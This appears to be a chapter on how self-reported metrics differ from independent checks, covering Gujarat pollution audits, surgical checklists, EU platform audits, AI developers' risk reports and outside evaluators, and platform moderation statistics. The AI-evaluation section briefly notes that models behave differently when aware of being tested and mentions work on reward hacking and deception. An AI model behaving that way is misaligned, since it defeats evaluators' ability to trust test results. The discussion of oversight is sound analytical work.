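For these back-checks, the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they also back-checked a sample of the plants audited in the usual way. Those plants' auditors did not know this might happen, and the results went only to the researchers.

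The clearest figures are for suspended particles in boiler smoke, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit. They placed 73 percent of all plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Back-checks of the same plants found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit.

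The back-check readings did not bunch just below the limit. They would have if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law demanded, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, so neither explains the bunching in the auditors' reports. The back-checks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low reading, which would mean that the reports hid good performance as well as bad.

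Across all the pollutants, about 56 percent of back-check readings met the standard. Auditors reported passes for those and for another 29 percent, which had failed. Although separate firms did the audits in Gujarat, their reports were closer to an internal signal than an external check, because a plant could replace any auditor who reported a violation.

The reform cut this false reporting by about four-fifths, from 29 percentage points to about five. But for particles in smoke, auditors still placed 39 percent of the reformed group in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

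### Whether the air and water got cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants where the audits had changed. Most of the improvement was in waste water, where the difference was 0.30 standard deviations. The difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

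The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants because of how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when the reading was above ten times the limit. Plants far over the limit therefore had the most to fear from an honest auditor, and they could cut their pollution a great deal and still be in violation. A regulator that judged the reform only by the compliance rate would have missed most of the benefit.

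The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants with usual audits had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and other samples from the same sites were also far above average.

Because the researchers assigned plants to the reform at random, they could attribute the difference to the reform as a whole. They could not separate the effects of random auditor assignment, central payment and back-checks, since every plant in the reformed group received all three. They have some evidence on the accuracy bonus, which began a year later. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been declining, but it rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started. This comparison is weaker than the main one because it assumes that nothing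 else changed for those plants at the same time.

The reform changed how individual firms reported, so its effect can't be explained only by more honest auditors being attracted to the work. Some firms audited both reformed and unreformed plants at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at reformed plants. The higher fee alone did not make honesty profitable, because taking real measurements added an estimated 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs and the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average.

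Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report invented readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, back-checks alone would do little, because auditors known for leniency would keep winning customers. They tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Two years was too short to show whether the gains would last, and the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors they were checking.

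### The surgical safety checklist

A surgical team can tick a box without doing the step it refers to, much as an auditor in Gujarat could write down a reading without taking it. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The team goes through some before anaesthesia, some before the first incision and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges and instruments.

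*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a test of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, with 3,733 patients before its introduction and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and major complications from 11 to 7 percent. The share of patients who received all six of the basic safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34 to 57 percent, so behaviour had changed as well as paperwork, though many teams still omitted at least one measure.

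Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used surgical safety checklists, and they reported almost universal use. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 215,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

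One explanation is that the Ontario teams completed the form but not the checks. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, took this view in an editorial published with the study, and added that hospitals need much longer than three months to introduce a checklist properly. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, found a large gap between records and practice. They watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision checks every time. No team carried out all 13 checks, and the average was four.

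The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could have contributed, and staff knew that researchers were studying them. The fall in deaths was statistically clear only at the hospitals in poorer countries. At the hospitals in rich countries, which are more like Ontario's, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

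The Ontario result is also compatible with a modest benefit. Its confidence interval runs from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. That rules out a reduction close to the first study's, which was nearly half, but a 10 percent reduction would still save many lives across the province.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) provides better evidence. Two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist one surgical specialty at a time, in random order, so that specialties still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. This makes it hard to argue that the checklist does nothing, and more plausible that Ontario hospitals used it poorly. Ontario's own figures can't confirm this, because the hospitals supplied the completion rates and no independent observers watched the operations.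 The death records showed that there was a problem, but they could not show whether the checks weren't being done properly or didn't help.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Each platform must also pay an independent auditor every year to judge whether it has met its obligations.

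Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports measure companies against the risks set out under the law but do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. In 2026 most platforms compared their child protection procedures with guidelines the European Commission had issued the year before, and Meta reported that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. An auditor could test that claim by reading Meta's policies and trying its settings, without finding out how many children had been contacted by strangers through Instagram or whether that number was falling.

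The figures in the reports have a similar limit. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as made with AI in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir point out that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. Like platforms' published removal figures, the number shows how much the company did, and readers would need an estimate of the total to know how much it missed.

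Platforms pay their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did, but the auditors' findings have not always been favourable. The consulting firm FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to verify the age of all its visitors. This violation was easy to see, however, and an auditor who overlooked it would have looked foolish. Flaws in how a platform's software ranks videos would be much easier to miss or understate.

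Pornhub argued that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk, but FTI rejected that reasoning. Somebody would have to survey children before and after the change to find out whether fewer of them saw pornography anywhere on the web, including on the sites they might go to instead. An audit of one platform's obligations can show that the platform broke the rule, but not how much the rule protects children.

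### Risk reports written by AI developers

AI developers write their own reports, whereas a plant in Gujarat had to let someone else write its report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out the company's case about the dangers of its Claude models, including the chance that a model with harmful aims could cause a catastrophe. It lists the claims the case depends on and the limitations of the evidence, and it includes Claude's review of the assessment. Anthropic trained the models, ran many of the tests, set the thresholds for concern and judged whether it had crossed them.

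One of those thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The public version of the August report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. That version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

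Outsiders learned of the difference because Anthropic had shared the private version with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, as Brinsa recounts. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

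Anthropic had been open with METR about its doubts, so the review partly served to tell the public how unsure the company already was. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

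METR also made its own estimate. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

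Even this outside estimate depended partly on Anthropic's measurements, because the main evidence was the company's own version of a public index that combines many benchmark scores. Progress on that index had become 1.9 times as fast, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the company's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

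Readers cannot judge most of the remaining evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since competitors would value details of how to speed up AI research. But it means Anthropic has the strongest reason to withhold the facts readers most need to check METR's conclusion. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

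### What evaluators may see and publish

METR had less information for its earlier reviews. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report's argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to pursue harmful aims. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in its reasoning but had no way to discover facts that Anthropic had omitted or got wrong. Anthropic could also veto the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

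A review of this kind can still improve a report. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

The terms for outside evaluators improved in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

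| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What the company can do to their reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | Only the company's internal risk report | Veto them or redact any part |
| METR's November assessment and review at Anthropic | The private risk report, other internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that it did and whether the findings depended on it |
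| OpenAI's pilots | Material within an agreed scope for each organisation | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without the company's advance approval. Employees can point out problems that nobody thought to include in the agreed scope, but they may be less willing to do so if their employer will hear about it. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that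 no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) regards the four organisations as credible and the work as valuable, but agrees that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise. Evaluators do at least have some freedom to describe the limits on their work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions it works under as an essential part of its agreement.

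Both companies still choose their evaluators, the feature of the Gujarat system that rewarded leniency. METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, but Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. These arrangements don't show that the evaluators are lenient, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic suggests that they aren't. But a company may not invite back an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome report. Paying evaluators from a central fund and having someone other than the developer assign them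 would remove the pressure to be lenient, although few organisations have the expertise to take part.

Back-checks would be harder to copy. An engineering college could repeat a pollution reading with the same instruments a few days later, but nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened. Evaluators can instead check the tests on which a company's argument depends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will investigate how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers intended). Repeating a test may not be enough to confirm its result, because earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. A boiler's smoke does not change when it is measured, but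 plant managers usually knew the date of an audit in advance and could turn on the filters that morning.

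## Trust and safety: removal counts, detection rates and the harm users meet

TikTok's count of 75.7 million labelled AI videos came from its trust-and-safety operation, the part of a platform that writes and enforces rules on matters such as fraud, nudity and hate speech. Trust-and-safety teams train software to recognise posts that break the rules, employ people to review doubtful cases, and answer users' reports and appeals. They can remove a post, show it to fewer people, or suspend the account behind it. A platform knows exactly how many posts it deleted last month, but not how many people lost their savings to fraud or stopped posting because of abuse.

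### Proactive rate, coverage and prevalence

Platforms often publish the number of posts they removed alongside a proactive rate, the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. Coverage is the share of all violating content that the platform finds or acts on. Platforms estimate prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules, by checking a sample of views.

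Suppose users publish 10,000 posts that break the rules, and the platform removes 400 of them. It found 388 itself and removed the other 12 after users reported them. Its proactive rate is 388/400, or 97 percent, and its coverage is 400/10,000, or 4 percent. The platform then moves the reporting form behind several more menus. Fewer users finish it, and removals after user reports fall from 12 to 4. The proactive rate rises to 99 percent, although the platform now removes 392 posts instead of 400.

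| | Found by the platform first | Removed after user reports | Proactive rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 388 | 12 | 97% | 4% |
| Reporting becomes harder | 388 | 4 | 99% | 3.9% |
| Software finds twice as much | 776 | 12 | 98.5% | 7.9% |
| Software finds twice as much and users report far more | 776 | 776 | 50% | 15.5% |

The platform in the last row has the lowest proactive rate and the highest coverage. The proactive rate leaves out the posts that stay up, 9,600 of them at the start. A platform can calculate the proactive rate from its own removal records alone, but to calculate coverage it has to estimate how much it missed.

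Coverage can mislead too, because a platform could reach 100 percent by deleting everything. Readers also need to know how many of the removed posts broke no rule.

Prevalence depends on how often each post is seen. If the 9,600 remaining posts receive 50,000 of the platform's 100 million views, prevalence is 0.05 percent. Suppose one post received 20,000 of those 50,000 views. Removing it before it spread would have cut prevalence to about 0.03 percent but raised coverage only from 4 to 4.01 percent. Prevalence is therefore closer to the outcome than coverage is, at least for posts that do harm by being seen.

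### Facebook's 97 percent

When Facebook first published figures on hate speech, its systems had found only 23.6 percent of the removed posts before users did. By October 2021 this share, called the proactive rate, was over 97 percent, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* by Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity.

Some of that rise may have come from having fewer complaints to act on. The Hans India's *Facebook Disputes Report Their AI Fail To Detect Hate Speech Or Violence* relays a Wall Street Journal report that, around 2019, Facebook cut the time human reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to the Journal, this helped make the company's AI look more successful than it was.

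But fewer complaints cannot explain most of the increase in the proactive rate. In its enforcement reports, Facebook counted about 1.6 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2017 and 31.5 million in the second quarter of 2021. At the published rates, the number its software found before users reported them rose from about 0.4 million to more than 30 million, while removals after user reports fell from about 1.2 million to under 1 million. If removals after user reports had stayed at 1.2 million, the proactive rate would still have reached about 96 percent. The software was finding far more hate speech, but these figures do not show how much it missed.

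Estimates of the share of hate speech that Facebook removed became public in 2021, when the former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a memo which estimated that Facebook was deleting "less than 5% of all of the hate speech posted to Facebook". The memo called this estimate optimistic. Earlier, more rigorous estimates had been closer to 3 percent, and the figure for violence and incitement was about 0.6 percent.

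The Journal reported similar numbers for a different quantity, views of hate speech. According to Geek News Central's *Facebook Still Has A Problem With Hate Speech* (2021), which summarises the Journal's report, Facebook's AI systems removed posts that had generated 3 to 5 percent of those views. ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* gives a senior engineer's estimate from mid-2019 of 2 percent, also of views.

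A share of posts and a share of views can differ widely. If Facebook was better at catching posts that many people saw, it would have removed a larger share of views than of posts. But if the estimate counted only views that had already happened, a post the software deleted before anybody saw it would have added nothing to it. The Journal's version also covers only automatic removals, while the memo's wording seems to include all deletions. Neither version accounts for hateful posts that Facebook left up but showed to fewer people. Still, every version implies that Facebook was removing only a few percent of the hate speech on the platform.

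A platform can have a proactive rate of 97 percent and coverage of 4 percent, but many people confused the two measures. In 2020, when Facebook's proactive rate was about 95 percent, Kissane found several news outlets reporting that its software caught 95 percent of all hate speech. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a similar mistake about terrorist propaganda. On 10 April 2018 he told senators that AI had flagged 99 percent of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content "that we take down". The next day he told a House committee that the systems took down 99 percent of such content on the platform, which is a claim about coverage.

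The memo also explained why coverage was low. Facebook paid people to label posts as hateful or not, trained software on the labels, and let the software delete posts automatically only when about 95 in every 100 deletions would be correct. The memo predicted that this approach was "never going to make much of a dent". Rosen defended the high threshold because a lower one would delete more posts by people describing or condemning the hate speech they had experienced. Such deletions do real harm, and the low coverage was partly a choice to protect legitimate posts. But another memo predicted that, without a major change in strategy, Facebook would struggle to act on more than 10 to 20 percent of hate speech in the short to medium term.

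### Prevalence and the people who label it

Responding to the leak, Rosen said that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and that critics should judge Facebook by prevalence. Hate speech then made up about 0.05 percent of content views, down by almost half over the previous three quarters. He attributed much of the fall to better AI, which also reduced the distribution of posts that the company wasn't sure enough about to delete.

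The share of hateful posts that Facebook deletes is a poor basis for judging the company on its own, because it does not measure how many people see those posts. If Facebook shows a hateful post to ten people instead of 10,000, it prevents most of the exposure, but its removal figures do not change. Facebook can also delete only a small share of hate speech while hate speech remains a small share of what users see, because most posts on Facebook have nothing to do with hate speech.

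But 0.05 percent is an average over all views. At that rate, somebody who sees 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days. If 1 percent of users received all the hateful views, they would see about ten hateful posts a day and everybody else would see none. A global average could also fall while conditions in a small country got worse. Kissane quotes an internal study which found that Facebook acted on only 0.23 percent of hate speech in Afghanistan. Internal figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower’s power* show that 84 percent of the company's work against misinformation in 2020 went to the United States.

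Facebook also wrote the definition of hate speech, drew the sample of views, and had its own reviewers decide which posts in the sample broke the rules. If it narrowed the definition, prevalence would fall immediately. Reviewers who did not recognise a slur in Burmese would miss it both on the platform and in the sample. Because prevalence is a share of all views, it could also fall if people watched more cooking videos.

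In an independent audit that Facebook had promised, the accounting firm EY concluded in 2022 that the company had fairly stated its figures for late 2021 according to its own criteria. The audit makes calculation errors less likely. Checking whether the criteria were right would require someone outside the company to label the same sample using a definition Facebook did not write, and the sample would have to be large enough to contain such rare posts.

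Prevalence is a much better measure than the proactive rate because Facebook cannot improve it just by making posts harder to report. But it is still an internal signal, because Facebook draws and labels the sample.

### The Ad Library as a test

Regulators can check a platform's content themselves instead of relying on its labels. Meta, Facebook's parent company, runs the Ad Library, a database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram that anyone can search by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were alarmed by ads for fake investments and for products supposedly endorsed by celebrities, and they searched the library to see how well Meta was dealing with such ads.

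Meta staff knew that regulators were using searches for fraudulent ads as a "simple test", according to internal documents described in a December 2025 Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management republished. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, they reported finding fewer than 100 in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Its communications ministry declined to comment, so the public doesn't know how much the clean search results influenced the decision.

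The searches were at first an external check, because regulators chose the terms and read the results themselves. They stopped being reliable when Meta could predict the terms, much as pupils' test scores in Texarkana became useless when the contractors knew the questions. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches turn up 500. If staff delete those 500, regulators see a 100 percent fall, but the total has fallen by only 5 percent.

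Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because staff removed the ads from Facebook and Instagram as well as from the library, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. Removing the ads did help the people who would otherwise have seen them. But the search results indicate how many scam ads remain only if staff look for scams equally hard everywhere, and Meta's staff looked hardest where they expected regulators to look. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", and the quantity staff were managing was "prevalence perception".

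Meta later used the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, with a list of keywords for each country that was "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, so ads that Meta had already blocked disappeared from the search results. Whenever an ad came up in a search, Meta's systems checked it against the company's rules again. This second check catches real scams, but ads that appear in searches get more scrutiny than other ads, so the results look cleaner than the platform as a whole.

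Stone also cited a 50 percent fall in user reports of scams over a year. Like New York's hiring complaints, that number depends on how many people notice a problem and report it. Data from victims would be harder for the company to influence. In February 2024, for example, Singapore police reported that more than 90 percent of social media fraud victims there had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. The figure is incomplete because many victims never go to the police, but the company doesn't collect it or control how people report the crime.

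### Advertiser verification in Taiwan

Meta's staff expected advertiser verification to reduce scams. They also estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8 percent. Meta decided to verify advertisers only where the law required it.

A 2023 law in Taiwan required advertisers of financial products to be verified. Meta's response disappointed regulators, so they extended the requirement to all advertisers the following year. Meta would face a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. Its staff calculated that the fines could exceed everything it earned in Taiwan, and the company hurried to comply.

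Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter rules had reduced the rate of investment scam ads by 96 percent and of ads impersonating people by 94 percent. Meta's own tests in markets with verification found that scam ads fell immediately by as much as 29 percent. The figures cover different kinds of ads and probably different periods. Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, opened a website where citizens could report fraud, and formed partnerships to detect it, so the whole 96 percent drop cannot be attributed to verification. The ministry has an interest in showing that its policy worked, and Meta in showing that verification achieves little. Even so, both sets of figures show an improvement, and Meta's staff had found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones.

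Part of the improvement was limited to Taiwan. Many scammers buy ads in several countries at once and let Meta's software decide where to show them. When the new rules blocked an ad in Taiwan, the software showed it more often elsewhere. According to a document from March 2025, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would be too.

Suppose a scammer pays for 100,000 views across Taiwan and four other markets, with 20,000 in each. If Taiwan blocks the ad and the software spends the whole budget in the other four, each of them gets 25,000 views. Views in Taiwan fall to zero, but the total stays the same. Taiwan's residents are better off, as its regulators wanted, but anyone who judged verification by results in Taiwan alone would overstate its effect on fraud worldwide. Meta's analysts concluded that only global enforcement would prevent the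 displacement.

Scam ads were still common elsewhere a year after the Reuters report. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) stated that millions of deceptive ads had generated billions of views in the European Union. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk, which had stayed largely unchanged over its first four annual risk reports. It suggested verifying advertisers, among other measures. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings.

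Without a total for comparison, a count of billions of views does not show whether scams are common or rare in what users see. BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026) describes an earlier test of how Meta responds when somebody points out a scam. Thirteen consumer groups flagged ads as illegal, and Meta rejected their reports on nearly 43 percent of them. The groups decided which ads to flag, so some of Meta's rejections may have been correct. But because Meta did not choose the ads, the test is harder to prepare for than a familiar keyword search.

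### Reports of child sexual abuse

Some trust-and-safety figures count cases that a platform passes to somebody else. American law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material, once they know about it, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house. NCMEC adds what information it can and sends the reports to police forces around the world. A platform can be fined for knowingly failing to report but loses little by sending a useless report, as with banks' suspicious activity reports.

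NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell partly because platforms could now combine many reports about one viral image into one. NCMEC estimated that the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. It also attributed some of the decline to encrypted messaging, which prevents platforms from seeing what users send. The lower count therefore did not show that adults were abusing fewer children.

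Investigators can act on only some of the reports. NCMEC separates those with enough information for police to consider, such as a user's details and a possible location, from those that contain too little information or concern a widely shared image. In 2022, roughly half of the platforms' reports had enough information. In 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, based largely on interviews with police, platforms and NCMEC staff. It found that officers received far more reports than they could investigate and struggled to tell which to open first. Two reports could look alike even if only one would lead to someone who was abusing a child. An estimated 5 to 8 percent of American reports led to an arrest.

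An arrest rate is an incomplete measure of how useful reports are, since a report can also help identify a victim or support an existing case. But the Stanford researchers found faults that platforms could fix, such as leaving important fields blank. Automatic detection can also increase the number of reports while making each one slower to use, because American investigators may need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the platform has looked at.

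The number of AI-related reports is a poor measure of how much abuse material people are creating with AI. NCMEC received 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that the total for 2025 had exceeded a million, and that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had scanned material it collected to train AI models and found matches with known abuse images. Most of the increase therefore came from existing images in training data rather than new images made with AI.

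Amazon's reports did not include the images' sources, and the head of NCMEC's reporting service called the reports "inactionable". Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, that it would lack this information because the data came from third parties. It also said it deliberately used a broad scanning threshold, which produced many false matches. The million reports were poor evidence of how much abuse material people were making with AI or how many children the reports might help. Removing abuse images from training data is still worthwhile, even if police cannot trace them.

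AI-made abuse material was nevertheless growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, confirmed 1,286 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024. This much smaller count is better evidence of the trend because the charity's analysts examined each video themselves, although it includes only the videos they found.

### Appeals Centre Europe

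An outside reviewer can also check a platform's decisions one at a time. Under the Digital Services Act, people in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body when a platform removes a post, suspends an account or leaves a harmful post up. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, is free for users. Its reviewers obtain the content and decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. Platforms must engage in good faith but do not have to accept the centre's decisions.

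Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. The centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 (59 percent) and agreeing with it in 1,193. In the other 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, and the centre normally ruled for the user by default. Counting those cases as overturned would raise the rate to 88 percent, but a default ruling is not evidence that the platform's original decision was wrong.

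Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 74 percent for the year to September 2026 in cases where reviewers could see the content. People bring disputes mainly when they think the platform has made a mistake, so this rate is not the share of all platform decisions that are wrong. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 2 percent wrong. If 74 of the 20,000 people it treated wrongly bring a dispute, along with 26 of the 980,000 it treated correctly, the overturn rate will be 74 percent. A platform that got 30 percent of its decisions wrong could have the same overturn rate.

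The rate also depends on what people complain about. In the year to March, nearly half of the decisions the centre reviewed concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. It overturned 70 percent of those. It overturned only 35 percent of account suspensions, but it could review fewer than 150. User groups helped make March 2026 the centre's busiest month.

The overturn rate probably rose from 59 to 74 percent partly because the mix of cases changed. Only 45 of the decisions reviewed in the year to March concerned scams that platforms had left up, compared with more than 1,000 in the year to September. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre found violations in 86 percent of those 1,000-plus cases. Adding 1,000 such cases to the earlier year's decisions would raise that year's overturn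 rate from 59 to about 66 percent, even if the platforms made no more mistakes than before.

The overturn rate is more useful for finding particular kinds of error. If a platform repeatedly leaves up posts that its own rules forbid, and reviewers overturn most of those decisions, the problem is worth investigating whatever the platform's overall error rate. The cases also come from outside the platform, so they can include harms that its software does not detect.

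Platforms still control much of the evidence. In the year to September, the centre requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google, which owns YouTube, and received two. YouTube said a year earlier, as quoted in *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. Protecting users' data is a legitimate concern, but the centre cannot properly review YouTube's removals while the disagreement lasts. It also receives no consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

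The centre's independence also needs checking. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *what we can learn from the first digital services act*, the centre began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its moderation decisions. The centre's overturn rates do not suggest that the grant has made it lenient towards Meta, but a high overturn rate does not prove independence, because the rate also depends on who brings the disputes.

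### Making it easier to report

A user's complaint can reach an outside reviewer only if the user manages to report the post. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* describes how platforms made this difficult. On Meta's services, users trying to report illegal content first saw a list of categories such as hate speech and harassment. Choosing one of these reported the post as a breach of Meta's own rules, and such a report places fewer legal duties on the company than a report of illegal content. The option for illegal content appeared further down the page and led to a long form that asked for details of the legal violation.

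In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that these steps put an unnecessary burden on users. On 30 November 2026 the Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that it had made Meta's proposed changes legally binding. Meta has four months to carry them out.

According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. Meta will fill in their names and the address of the post, and users can choose a category such as fraud without writing a legal explanation. The company will also remove prompts urging people to consult a lawyer before reporting. Users who appeal against a moderation decision will be able to explain why and attach up to three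 files. These are the first commitments the Commission has accepted from Meta under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

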